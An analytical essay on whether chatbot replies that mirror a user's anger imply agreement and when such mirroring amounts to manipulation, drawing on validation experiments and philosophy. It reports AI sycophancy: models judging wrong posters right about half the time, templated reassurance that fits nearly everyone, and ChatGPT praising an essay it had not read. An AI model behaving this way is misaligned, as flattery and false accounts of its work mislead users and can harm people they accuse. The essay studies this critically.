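Some studies of validation compare it with invalidation. In an experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011), people received either validating or invalidating replies to what they said about a stressful task. *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, by Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, reports that negative feelings and physiological arousal were lower with validation than with invalidation. It points out that the validating replies may have calmed people down, or the invalidating ones may have upset them.

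To separate these explanations, Greville-Harris and colleagues added a group who received no feedback. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three sets of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each set, two of the three groups told the experimenter how they had felt, and the experimenter replied for about two minutes with prepared statements similar to Shenk and Fruzzetti's. The no-feedback group described their feelings in an online form.

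The validating replies included "lots of people have said that they felt that way", which legitimises a feeling as well as reflecting it. The invalidating ones included "you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this". People who heard the invalidating replies became more aroused and distressed on several measures than people who heard validating replies or nothing. The latter two groups did not differ significantly.

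If this experiment had compared only validating and invalidating replies, validation would have looked helpful, even though most of the difference came from the invalidation. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of approval with disapproval has that weakness. Their participants may have been reacting mainly to the unusual experience of a chatbot telling them they had behaved badly.

The volunteers who did the arithmetic rated their mood and how safe they had felt, and the researchers recorded measures such as heart rate and sweating. The researchers didn't report what the volunteers believed about the task, although one of the replies could have changed it. Someone who is struggling with arithmetic may think he is stupid. If he hears that lots of people felt the same, he has some evidence that the task is hard. A remark that legitimises a feeling can therefore give someone information about his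 situation, and in this case the information would have been correct.

The man could draw a similar conclusion from "Anyone would be", but less reliably, because that remark is about how the slides look, not who had the idea.

An experiment at Ohio State University came closer to his situation because it used people's own anger. Students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had been intensely angry, then told a researcher about it, according to Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive*. Their stories involved roommates, unfaithful partners, parents and a theft. The researcher answered some students with phrases like "I understand you feel angry", which reflects the anger, or "Of course you'd be angry about that", which legitimises it. The researcher asked others questions like "Why would that make you angry?"

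Guideposts' *I understand why you feel that way* reports that nearly all of the 307 students felt worse while recalling the event. Those who heard validating replies soon returned to their earlier mood, while the others continued to feel worse. The questionnaires measured mood, so we can't tell whether a student who heard "Of course you'd be angry about that" became surer that her roommate had been at fault. The researchers also used reflecting and legitimising phrases in the same condition, so it's unclear which kind helped.

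### An experiment that would separate the replies

A direct test would need people who are angry with someone, such as a colleague, friend or relative, because they suspect but aren't certain that this person deliberately wronged them. Each would write an account of what happened and estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the other person did it. They would then receive a reply and make the estimate again.

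To test whether mirroring changes what people believe about their situation, a study has to ask them about the other person's conduct. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right their own behaviour had been, and someone could give a higher rating because he felt better about himself. It would help to ask separately how much anger the conduct would deserve if it had happened, because a reply might convince someone that a theft deserves fury without changing how likely he thinks it is that the theft happened.

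The researchers would give each of five groups a different reply: "You're furious", "You're furious, but I can't judge what happened", "Anyone would be furious", "She did steal it", or something neutral like "Okay, I see". Neutral replies can come across as approving, so a sixth group should write their accounts and get no reply. This would show how much people's certainty changes just from telling the story.

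Endorsement is useful mainly as a check on the experiment. Everyone would expect hearing "She did steal it" to make people more certain that she did, at least if they think the listener might know. If it doesn't, the experiment probably can't detect smaller effects either.

The four views make different predictions about how the other replies would affect people's estimates. The table lists these predictions relative to the estimates of people who got no reply.

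| | Sharing the feeling is approving of it | Not objecting implies agreement | Understanding includes agreement | Reflection isn't endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Okay, I see."** | No change | Surer | Little change | No change |
| **"You're furious."** | Surer only if the listener sounds angry too | Surer, about as much as after "Okay, I see" | Surer, and more so than after "Okay, I see" | No change, if people know what reflection is for |
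| **"You're furious, but I can't judge what happened."** | Surer only if the listener still sounds angry | No change | Still somewhat surer, or else feeling less understood | No change |
| **"Anyone would be furious."** | Surer, because the listener would feel the same | Surer, because the listener had a chance to object | Surer, because the listener seems to understand | Surer only if people hear it as a judgement of what she did |

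The neutral reply is a good test of the view that people hear agreement because nobody objects. Neither "Okay, I see" nor "You're furious" raises an objection, so if only the second makes people surer, the listener's recognition of the feeling must also contribute. The test would be less clear if "Okay, I see" sounded bored, so the researchers should also ask people whether the listener seemed interested.

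Adding "I can't judge what happened" cancels anything people infer from the lack of an objection. The researchers should also ask people how well understood they feel after this reply, since naive realists may take the doubt as a failure to understand.

To test Smith's view, the researchers would need recordings as well as text. An actor could say "You're furious" once with obvious anger and once calmly. Smith's account predicts that people will become surer after the angry version. But they might also become surer because they assume an angry listener has other reasons to believe the accusation, so finding a difference would support Smith less strongly than finding none would count against him.

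The firmest prediction comes from the clinical view, on which reflection shouldn't affect the estimates of people who know its purpose. The researchers could test this by explaining that purpose to half the participants in advance, as a therapist might at a first session. If reflection then makes only the other half more certain, clinicians are right about what a reflection means but can't assume that strangers know it.

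After reading the reply, people should also rate how likely the listener thinks the accusation is to be true. That would distinguish people who mistake a reflection for agreement but give it no weight from those who take it as evidence. If people became surer of the accusation while correctly reporting that the listener had no opinion, a more likely cause than perceived agreement would be that the reflection had kept their attention on their anger.

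Judging by how much ratings varied in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, such an experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect a fifth as large as theirs. Asking people for an estimate before the reply as well as after it could reduce this to about 500, if the two estimates were similar enough. One reply may also have too small an effect to measure, so the researchers might prefer a conversation of several rounds and a further estimate two days later, as Nils and Rimé did.

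Naive realism should most affect people who are already nearly certain, so the researchers would have to recruit some of them as well as people with real doubts. People who start at 98 out of 100 can hardly become surer, so the researchers would learn more by measuring whether their certainty declines over the following days, and whether it declines more slowly after their feeling is reflected back than after no reply.

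Researchers could also test whether reflection discourages people from checking. Suppose each participant suggests a slogan to a partner, who is really an actor, and later sees a very similar slogan under the partner's name. The participant complains to a listener, who either replies "You're furious" or says nothing. A researcher then offers to show the participant the partner's dated notes, which would reveal whether the partner had written the slogan before they met. If fewer people accept the offer after hearing "You're furious", reflection will have affected what they go on to believe, even if both groups thought copying was equally likely when they made the choice.

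## Does a machine's reflection carry the same meaning?

A chatbot can reply "You're furious" to the man with the stolen idea in the same words a friend would use. But two of the explanations for why he hears confirmation in those words depend on facts about the speaker. Smith's explanation requires a speaker who has considered the case and found that he shares the anger. The explanation based on implicature requires one who could have objected and chose not to.

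### What a machine may lack

People generally see AI as unable to feel, care or be emotionally invested in a relationship, according to earlier research that Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite. If people are right, a chatbot has no anger to compare with the man's, so it can't approve of his anger by noticing that the two match. Smith's "conditional sympathy" doesn't apply either, because the chatbot wouldn't share his anger even if it stopped to think.

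Even without feeling anything, a machine might do something like trying the case if its reply depended on the details. For example, if the man added that his colleague had mentioned a similar project in March, a system that took the facts into account would sometimes reply differently.

A fluent reply doesn't prove that this has happened. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a 2025 conversation in which Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called the first one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. This became clear when it later quoted lines she hadn't written. "You're furious" contains no detail that could expose a chatbot in this way, since the man supplied the feeling himself.

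Grice's account of implicature depends on the beliefs of both the speaker and the hearer. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot calculates what text is likely to come next, and that this design gives us no good reason to think it has beliefs. If so, a chatbot's "You're furious" can't implicate that it agrees.

Connolly points out that if implicature requires hearers to have beliefs too, people can't implicate anything to a chatbot. He told one that he was delighted when the credits of a film started rolling, and it replied as if he hadn't enjoyed the film. Yet by Grice's standard he had implicated nothing, which may be a reason to doubt the standard as much as the chatbot.

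Even if a chatbot implicates nothing, its sentences can still be true or false. Stone and Stojnić defend this against philosophers who think meaningful language requires a speaker with the right intentions. In one of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse could then carry out a patient's test and fairly claim to have followed instructions, though the doctor never meant to give the nurse any.

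So "She did steal it" and "You were betrayed" are accusations against the colleague even if no person wrote them. But "You're furious" doesn't state agreement. The man hears agreement because the speaker seems to have chosen not to object, and here perhaps nobody made that choice.

Some scholars would reply that implicatures are inferences the text licenses, whatever the speaker intends. A chatbot's reply could then implicate agreement, just as a friend's could. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice*, describes this view and opposes it. She isn't persuaded that a speaker could implicate something without intending to. But even if she is wrong, the man may infer agreement only if he can reasonably expect a chatbot to object when it has grounds to, and that depends on how chatbots behave.

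### Intentions from the designers

Designers might supply the missing intention. When a bank's computer fills in a form letter, or a station sign summarises how the trains are running, nobody composes the sentence at the time, but somebody planned what it would convey. Passengers can even learn from what the sign omits. If the 8.15 isn't listed among the delayed trains, they can conclude that it is on time, because the designers connected the sign to information about the trains and meant people to read it that way.

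Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots work like this, because no designer decided what ChatGPT would output about Guinzburg's essays. But designers do make general choices. A company might instruct its chatbot to acknowledge users' feelings first. "You're furious" would then carry out somebody's intention, but that intention would be about upset users in general, and would come from people who have never heard of the man's colleague. A company could also instruct its chatbot to object whenever an accusation goes beyond the evidence. If the instruction worked, the man could learn something from the lack of an objection, just as he could from the station sign when it leaves out the 8.15.

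Other philosophers look in the machine itself for something less demanding than an intention. Connolly describes a proposal by Green and Michel to replace intentions with objectives, which don't seem to require consciousness or a belief that one can succeed. Piwek, in *Conversational large language models are speakers*, asks whether training might give models implicit intentions, and cites the view that people's reports of their intentions are usually rationalisations after the fact. Either idea would make it easier to count a chatbot as a speaker, but neither shows that a chatbot outputs "You're furious" to convey that she stole the idea. Comforting the user would be at least as likely an objective.

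The man could learn something from a chatbot's failure to object even if the chatbot had no intentions. A smoke alarm has none, but if it reliably goes off when there is smoke, its silence is good evidence that the kitchen isn't on fire. Someone who knows the battery is flat learns nothing from the silence. So it matters more to the man whether his chatbot tends to object when people are wrong than whether it can mean anything by not objecting.

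### Hearing a person in the text

People may hear agreement in a machine's reflection whatever philosophers decide about its meaning. Stone and Stojnić recall ELIZA, the original chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s as a caricature of a Rogerian therapist. It matched patterns in what people typed and turned their words into follow-up questions. Weizenbaum reported that people who played along still felt very much as though they were talking to a sympathetic human being.

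Stone and Stojnić quote Emily Bender and her colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that people are predisposed to hear meaning and intent in language, whether or not anyone put them there. If that is right, the man may look for an implied meaning in a chatbot's reply as he would in a friend's, without first asking whether a chatbot can imply anything.

Fintan Mallory, a philosopher whom Connolly discusses, has a less worrying view. He thinks users knowingly engage in make-believe, treating a chatbot's output as if it meant what a person would mean by it. Someone who only pretends that a chatbot is on his side has no reason to become surer that his colleague is a thief. But people cry at films they know are fiction, and the man might feel just as vindicated by agreement he knows is imaginary.

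Naive realism requires less of the machine than the other explanations do, because the man only has to think that the chatbot has understood him and is fair. He may find it easier to believe that the chatbot is fair than that a friend is, since the chatbot has never met the colleague and doesn't have to worry about a quarrel.

### What an AI label changes

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who people thought wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But people felt less heard when they realised that a message came from AI. The researchers define feeling heard as perceiving that one is understood, validated and valued. The man might therefore still think that the chatbot had identified his anger correctly,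 and feel less heard only because nobody at the other end valued him.

Later studies have mostly found the same two effects. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two recent reviews, in which all 19 effect sizes and 13 of 15 studies favoured AI-written replies. They also cite experiments from 2025 in which people found a reply less empathic if they thought AI had written it, whether or not it had. The wider research is less consistent. Raveendhran and Foulk describe some studies in which social behaviour from AI felt unfulfilling or inappropriate, and others in which people responded to it in meaningful ways.

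These studies measured what people thought of the reply, which may not affect what they conclude about their own situation. Cheng and colleagues measured both in their experiment with replies labelled as human or AI. The human label raised ratings of the responder's integrity by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and of the reply's quality by about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet it had no significant effect on how right people thought they had been or on their willingness to make amends. It also didn't significantly change the effect of approval. Cheng and colleagues cite similar findings about the persuasiveness of AI-generated messages, including those in a 2026 paper by Gallegos and others.

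The experiment had only about 200 people in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point in how much approval mattered. We also may not learn much about reflection from it, because the replies gave reasons. A reader who distrusts a source can still assess its argument for himself and be convinced. "You're furious" offers no argument about the theft, so if the man discounts the listener, the reply gives him no other reason to think his anger is justified.

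Some evidence suggests that labels matter when a text gives no reasons. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. Headlines are only partly comparable to reflected feelings, because a headline makes a claim that readers can doubt, while "You're furious" makes no claim about the colleague.

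An experiment could also help to separate the explanations by giving everyone the same reply, "You're furious," and telling some people that it came from a person and others that it came from a chatbot. If people take the reply as confirmation because they think the listener is angry too, the chatbot label should remove most of the effect, at least among those who think machines can't be angry. If they take it as confirmation because they think a fair judge has understood them, the chatbot label should make little difference, or might even strengthen the effect.

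Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the latter. Among participants who thought the responder was objective, approval had a larger effect on how right they thought they had been and on their willingness to make amends. That fits naive realism, but the researchers didn't control who saw the responder as objective, so those participants may have differed from the others in some other way.

*Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, a 2026 conference abstract by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes a more direct comparison of human and AI sources. In the planned experiment, 180 people judge whether general-knowledge statements are true, see conflicting answers from a human and an AI, and then choose which to agree with. Some participants learn that the AI is more accurate, some learn that the human is, and the rest learn nothing about accuracy. If people care only about accuracy, human and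 AI sources described as equally reliable should be equally persuasive. When they wrote the abstract, the researchers had no results for this comparison and had completed only a preliminary study of 100 people to help choose the statements.

Their participants at least have facts about accuracy. The man doesn't know how often his chatbot is right about who stole what from whom, and it would be hard for anyone to find out.

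### Replies that fit nearly everyone

How chatbots usually reply is easier to measure. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared two sets of supportive replies to Reddit posts. The first contained 303 replies by three models and 290 by 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field. The researchers had asked these people to write as a close friend would. The second contained 2,962 replies by newer versions of the models and 1,000 popular Reddit comments. The researchers labeled each phrase by its function, such as paraphrasing or giving advice, using a language model for the second set, and looked for sequences that many replies shared.

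They found that most of the models' replies fit a template. The reply may start with sympathy, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases what the person said, mixed with reassurance about their feelings. Next, it may encourage the person before moving on to advice, information and more paraphrasing, which may alternate with further comfort. The table shows how many replies fit the template.

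| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT models** | 83% | 69% |
| **Llama models** | 85% | 83% |
| **Qwen models** | 90% | 60% |
| **People** | 40% | 6% |

The second set is the fairer test, because the researchers worked out the template from the first. When a model's reply fitted the template, the template accounted for an average of 81 to 92 per cent of the reply, depending on the model.

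Two replies can fit the template without sharing a sentence. In the first set, the models also had instructions to write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words, while the people had no word limit. The Reddit commenters were simply replying to strangers, and 68 per cent of them brought in their own experiences, which the template leaves out. So the difference between models and people may partly reflect what each was trying to do.

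Readers also rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones. When 500 people scored replies from the first set from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them, the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 and the human writers averaged 3.71. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template helps to explain this, but they didn't test the same replies with and without it, so the difference may have other causes.

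Training helps explain why supportive replies are common. Stone and Stojnić describe how developers build a model that predicts which replies human raters prefer, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Raters often prefer a reply that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints him. The scores also reflect the preferences of many raters who know nothing about the current user's situation. A supportive reply may therefore be one that most people would have liked, regardless of what happened at the office.

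The paraphrase in a reply depends on what the man typed, so an accurate one is evidence that the chatbot has processed his words correctly. But the models reassured nearly everyone, whatever the trouble was, so being told that his anger makes sense gives him very little evidence about whether it does. The same would be true of a friend who told everybody that their anger made sense.

The models also rarely asked questions to understand the person better. In the first set, only 1 to 11 per cent of each model's replies did so, though these were single replies, and a chatbot might ask more in a longer conversation. A friend who asks when the colleague started working on her slides shows some interest in whether the accusation is true. If a chatbot never asks, it can't find out what the man has left out.

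### What a user would need to know

To discount a reflection properly, the man would need to know how often his chatbot reflects people's feelings and reassures them. If it does so for nearly everyone, he shouldn't take it as a comment on his case. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several conversations. But a user who can predict that a reply will begin with "It's understandable" still won't know how often the chatbot tells people they are wrong.

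That second rate matters because a missing objection is informative only if the chatbot objects more often to mistaken accounts than to sound ones. Cheng and colleagues provide part of the evidence he would need. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and made each model decide whether the poster was in the right or in the wrong. On average, the models judged the poster to be in the right in 51 per cent of cases.

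The man couldn't assume that figure applied to his own chatbot, because the researchers tested these models in 2025 and forced them to give a verdict, which an ordinary reply doesn't require. GPT-5.6, which Chi and colleagues tested more recently, offered another interpretation in most of its replies. A reply without one would be some evidence that the man was right only if the model offered other interpretations more often when people were mistaken. He would need figures for the system he was using, and new ones whenever the company changed it.

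He would also have to remember that the chatbot has only his side of the story. He knows this, since he typed it himself, but he may not think of it when the reply sounds balanced. Cheng and colleagues note that people often expect AI to be neutral, but even a neutral judge who had heard only from the man wouldn't know about the colleague's notebook.

Companies more readily disclose that a chatbot is a machine than how often it objects to what users say. Connolly, whose examples date from 2023, notes that many companies regularly reminded users that they were talking to a machine. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that AI had written the reply were about as influenced by it as those who thought a person had, and such reminders don't tell users how often a chatbot objects.

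Cheng and colleagues propose cues that would make users aware of a model's tendency to affirm them, but they don't describe any product that uses such cues. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare the cues' possible effect to losing trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. They leave it to future research to determine which disclaimers or lessons would work.

A chatbot that tells a user "You're furious" could add "I've only heard your side". This would weaken any suggestion that the chatbot agrees with the user's accusation, and the chatbot could say it without assessing that accusation.

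The man can also run a test on the chatbot that would be awkward with a friend. He can start a new conversation, with memory of the first one switched off, and tell the story as his colleague might: she has been working on an idea since the spring, and now a man in her department is telling people that she stole it from him. If the chatbot replies that she must be furious and that anyone would be, he will know that either of them could have got the same reassurance.

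## When does mirroring count as persuasion or manipulation?

If a chatbot would reassure the man and his colleague in the same words, its reply to him is not evidence of who had the idea. He may still become more confident that she stole it, although nobody has argued for that or told him anything new.

### How an accusation gains a second supporter

Anger involves a judgment about the situation, so a man who says he is furious with his colleague is also implying that she wronged him. When his friend replies "You're furious", he hears his own feeling in another person's voice, and the judgment may seem to come from that person too. It can then feel as if two people think she wronged him, though his friend has only repeated what he said he felt.

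When the friend says "You're furious", he describes the man's feeling and makes no claim about the colleague. If he had said "She stole it", the man could have asked how the friend knew, and the friend would have had to answer, "Because you told me." Nobody asks that about "You're furious", and since the man is furious, even the colleague couldn't object if she overheard it.

*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, uses an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. When the United States renamed its War Department the Department of Defense, the new name presupposed that somebody was threatening the country, and people who used it went along with that assumption without having to consider it. Saying "You're furious that she stole it" to a man who had been wondering whether she did can have the same effect.

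### What a reflection should do to his confidence

Suppose the man thinks it as likely as not that his anger fits what she did. He tells a friend, who reflects people's anger 90 per cent of the time when it fits and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Otherwise the friend asks a question or changes the subject. (All the figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements.)

In 200 conversations like this, half of them about anger that fits, the friend would reflect fitting anger 90 times and unfitting anger 30 times. So 90 of his 120 reflections, or 75 per cent, would be of anger that fits. Because he is three times as likely to reflect the man's anger if it fits, a reflection raises the odds that it fits from even to 3 to 1.

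Suppose the man describes his anger to a system that reflects back 95 per cent of all anger, whether or not it is justified. The reflection is just as likely if his anger is unjustified, so it shouldn't change his confidence that his anger is justified.

| | Reflects anger that fits | Reflects anger that doesn't fit | Ratio | His confidence after one reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
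| **System** | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The man makes a mistake if he gives the system's reflections the same weight as his friend's. If the system reflects his anger three times, and he gives each reflection the friend's ratio of 3 to 1 and treats them as independent, he multiplies 3 by 3 by 3 and gets 27 to 1. He is then about 96 per cent sure that his anger is justified, when he should still be at 50. Even if his colleague did nothing wrong, the system will reflect his anger three times running in about 86 per cent of such conversations, so he will probably become nearly certain anyway.

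Repetition can also mislead him about his friend. A friend who says "You're furious" three times in an evening probably formed that opinion only once, so the man's confidence should stay at about 75 per cent.

The man should also lose confidence if his friend asks a question instead of reflecting his anger. The anger fits what happened in only 10 of the 80 conversations where the friend doesn't reflect it, so his confidence should fall to 12.5 per cent. Few people would lose that much confidence because a friend asked a question. But someone who gains confidence from every reflection, and loses none when a reflection doesn't come, will become surer over time that their anger is justified, regardless of what happened.

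If the friend knows only what the man has told him, his judgment can add something only if he notices a detail the man has overlooked or judges the details better than an angry person can.

A more careful person would allow for the possibility that the listener is not impartial. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models two kinds of user, both of whom otherwise reason perfectly from what they observe. The first assumes the chatbot is impartial, when it actually picks whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just expressed. The second suspects that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and uses its replies to judge both the answer to her question and whether the chatbot is sycophantic.

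In the example of the stolen idea, suppose the man thinks his listener is equally likely to be as discerning as the friend or as indiscriminate as the system. One reflection should then raise his confidence that his anger is justified from 50 to about 60 per cent, and three should raise it only to about 64, even if he counts them as independent. After three, the chance that his listener reflects everything has also risen, from 50 to 69 per cent. The more readily a listener reflects his anger, the more he should suspect that it would do so whether or not the anger was justified.

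### Evidence made from one's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general version of this. A user has some initial evidence, d₀, and picks a hypothesis, h\*, with a probability that matches how strongly the evidence supports it. The chatbot should reply with evidence from the world, but instead it generates a reply, d₁, that would be likely if h\* were true. The user treats d₁ as independent evidence and updates in the normal way:

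p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)

The average belief in h, taken over the hypotheses users might pick and the replies they might get, is p(h | d₀), which is what they believed at the start. So users as a group learn nothing, yet each becomes steadily surer of the hypothesis he or she happened to pick.

Imagine 100 people with the man's evidence, of whom 50 guess theft and 50 guess coincidence. After enough conversations with such a chatbot, each will be sure of their original guess. Being mistaken about where the replies come from is enough to cause this, even if none of them is biased or wants to be right.

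Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, each person guessed the rule, rated how likely the guess was to be right, and received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. When the numbers came from a random list of even ones, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. When the model was told to choose numbers that fitted their guess, 8.4 per cent did. When it had no instructions about which numbers to choose, 5.9 per cent did. They report that this ordinary version also inflated people's confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic.

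The confidence results are a little less secure, because 16 per cent of the people who got random numbers left without giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose numbers fitted their guess. Guessing a number rule also differs from having a grievance reflected back. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and receives 8, 10, 12 learns that this sequence obeys the rule. The man who is told "You're furious" learns nothing new about his colleague, so he has even less reason to become surer, though he may also be less inclined to treat the remark as evidence.

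### Trying to lead someone astray

None of this shows that the listener persuaded the man. Persuading someone, in the ordinary sense, means trying to change his mind, and rational persuasion does this by giving reasons. A friend who says "You're furious" to show he is listening isn't trying to change the man's mind or giving him reasons, even if the man becomes surer as a result.

Manipulation is harder to rule out, because it needn't involve arguments. But not every influence that works without arguments is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people dress up for job interviews to make an impression, and hardly anybody would call that manipulative.

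The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that someone acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, or fall further short than they already do. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and emotions should be appropriate to what happened. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some sadness would be appropriate, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her.

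A listener with a grudge against the colleague could do this by reflection. If the man says he is "a bit put out" and the listener replies "You're furious", the listener is offering him a stronger emotion than he expressed. Noggle also thinks emotions should draw attention to things only as far as those things are relevant, so a listener could act manipulatively by reflecting the man's anger and deliberately ignoring his doubts.

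Whether mirroring counts as persuasion or manipulation depends on what the listener is trying to do. Noggle considers a case in which Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. The same applies to the man's friend. If the friend thinks mild annoyance would be about right, sees that the man is furious, and expects "You're furious" to calm him down, he is trying to bring the man's anger closer to the level he thinks is right. Noggle would call that counselling, even though the friend gives the man no reasons to be less angry.

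Whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideal as the influencer sees it. Noggle compares this with lying, since a person who says something he believes is false has lied even if it turns out to be true. So a rival who stokes the man's anger while believing the colleague is innocent acts manipulatively, even if she did steal the idea. Stoking his anger isn't manipulative if the listener sincerely thinks she is a thief, even if she is innocent. Noggle adds that sincere people may deserve criticism for other reasons, such as holding racist beliefs.

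Some philosophers think influence is manipulative only if the mental state it produces is actually faulty, whatever the influencer believes. By that standard, the rival wouldn't be manipulating the man by making him angry about a real theft, but might be if he made the man angrier than the theft deserved. The sincere listener could be manipulating the man if there had been no theft. This view would better explain why the man might feel manipulated, but Noggle objects that people would then often manipulate others without being able to tell.

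### When the listener only means to comfort

Suppose the friend thinks the colleague did nothing wrong and says "You're furious" only to make the man feel less alone. On Noggle's view, the friend isn't acting manipulatively, because he isn't trying to give the man a false belief or an unfitting emotion. The man may take the reply as agreement, but the friend doesn't intend that, even if he can see it might happen.

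It would be different if the friend expected the man to take the reply as agreement and be comforted by that. The friend would then be trying to make the man believe something false about what the friend thinks. His motive would be kind, but Noggle's account makes no exception for kind motives.

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it is too broad. She requires the influence to succeed and to affect the person's mind fairly directly, which rules out slipping someone a drug. She also excludes lying and simple intimidation. Finally, the influence must make the person fall short of an ideal in a way that typically isn't in that person's self-interest, or probably isn't in the circumstances.

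She agrees with Noggle that whether you manipulate someone by causing an emotion depends on whether you consider that emotion inappropriate, in kind or in degree. A father manipulates his daughter if he makes her feel guiltier about a holiday than he thinks is warranted, but not if he makes her feel guilty about embezzling money. If the colleague did steal the idea and the friend thinks fury is the right response, the friend doesn't manipulate the man by strengthening his fury.

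A good motive isn't enough to excuse the friend, though. In another of Barnhill's cases, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though it is good for the patient. So the friend could be manipulating the man if he comforts him by deliberately letting him think they agree.

On Barnhill's view, a plain lie isn't manipulation, so the friend isn't manipulating the man if he says "She did steal it" without believing it. But he may well be if he creates the same false belief by saying "You're furious" and letting the man draw his own conclusion. That doesn't make the reflection worse than the lie, but it explains why people might call someone manipulative who has said nothing false.

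Barnhill's clause about self-interest makes the anger's effect on the man relevant. She imagines a political adviser who motivates a president by stirring up his malice towards an opponent. This doesn't seem manipulative to her if the malice is cold and under the president's control, but it does if the malice is hot enough to make him act rashly. Similarly, stoking the man's fury may be manipulative if it is likely to make him email the whole department. If he would calmly use the fury to get credit for his work, stoking it might not be manipulative, even if the listener thinks the fury doesn't fit. This seems too lenient, since the colleague could lose her reputation either way.

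The 2014 version of Barnhill's definition of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, doesn't mention intention or specify whose ideals count. Read literally, it could include a friend who accidentally makes someone's unfitting anger worse.

### Indifference to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk focuses on how the manipulator chooses a method, rather than on whether the anger fits. In his view, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Those reasons may exist, and the manipulator may know about them, but he would have used the same method even if it had left them hidden.

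This account gives a different result from Noggle's when the anger fits. Suppose the colleague did steal the idea, and a listener who wants the man to stay angry says "You're furious" because it works. The listener would have said it whether or not it helped the man see any reason for anger. Klenk would count this as manipulative, although the man ends up with a true belief and a fitting emotion. It wouldn't be manipulative if the listener, wanting the man to know why anger was appropriate, pointed out that the colleague's slides repeated a mistake from the man's own notes.

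Comfort is a harder case for Klenk's account. A friend who says whatever will calm the man, without caring whether it gives him any reason to feel better, seems to fit the definition of manipulation. But an accurate reflection can give the man a reason to feel understood, because it shows that his friend has understood him. A friend who reflects the feeling for that purpose isn't indifferent to reasons. The friend would be indifferent if he were just as happy for the man to feel understood by someone who hadn't been paying attention.

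Klenk accepts that his definition is broad. It covers parents who get small children to do something without explaining why, and he suspects this kind of manipulation is often permissible. So a friend could be manipulative in Klenk's sense without doing anything wrong.

Klenk also argues, against the popular view, that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He imagines an expert in online advertising who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and why, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, he argues, a person could stop an influence from being manipulation just by noticing it, and governments might educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. A chatbot could therefore still be manipulative even if it told users that it reflected nearly everyone's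 feelings.

### Manipulation by a system

Noggle's account is hard to apply to chatbots because it requires an intention to lead another person astray. If a chatbot has no view about how angry the man should be, it can't try to make him angrier than it thinks he should be.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) draws on Noggle's work but doesn't require a system to intend to manipulate anyone. It suggests looking instead at what developers trained the system to achieve, and whether a person's response helps the system achieve it. If users give higher ratings to replies that leave them feeling vindicated, the man's unjustified certainty may serve the system's objective even though nobody wanted him to have it.

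Indifference is easier to find in a machine than an intention to mislead. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of YouTube's recommendations, which are designed to be effective regardless of whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it. If developers train a chatbot to give the replies people rate most highly, its reflections may be indifferent in the same way. They would be less indifferent if the developers rewarded replies for helping people work out whether their anger was justified.

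Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that the definition of manipulation affects what designers build. A company that thinks manipulation is hidden influence will add a notice, while one that thinks it is indifference to reasons will have to change how the chatbot chooses its replies. Klenk also warns against definitions so wide that they overburden designers, and his own could do the same if it counted every comforting reply as a fault.

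### The case for comforting people anyway

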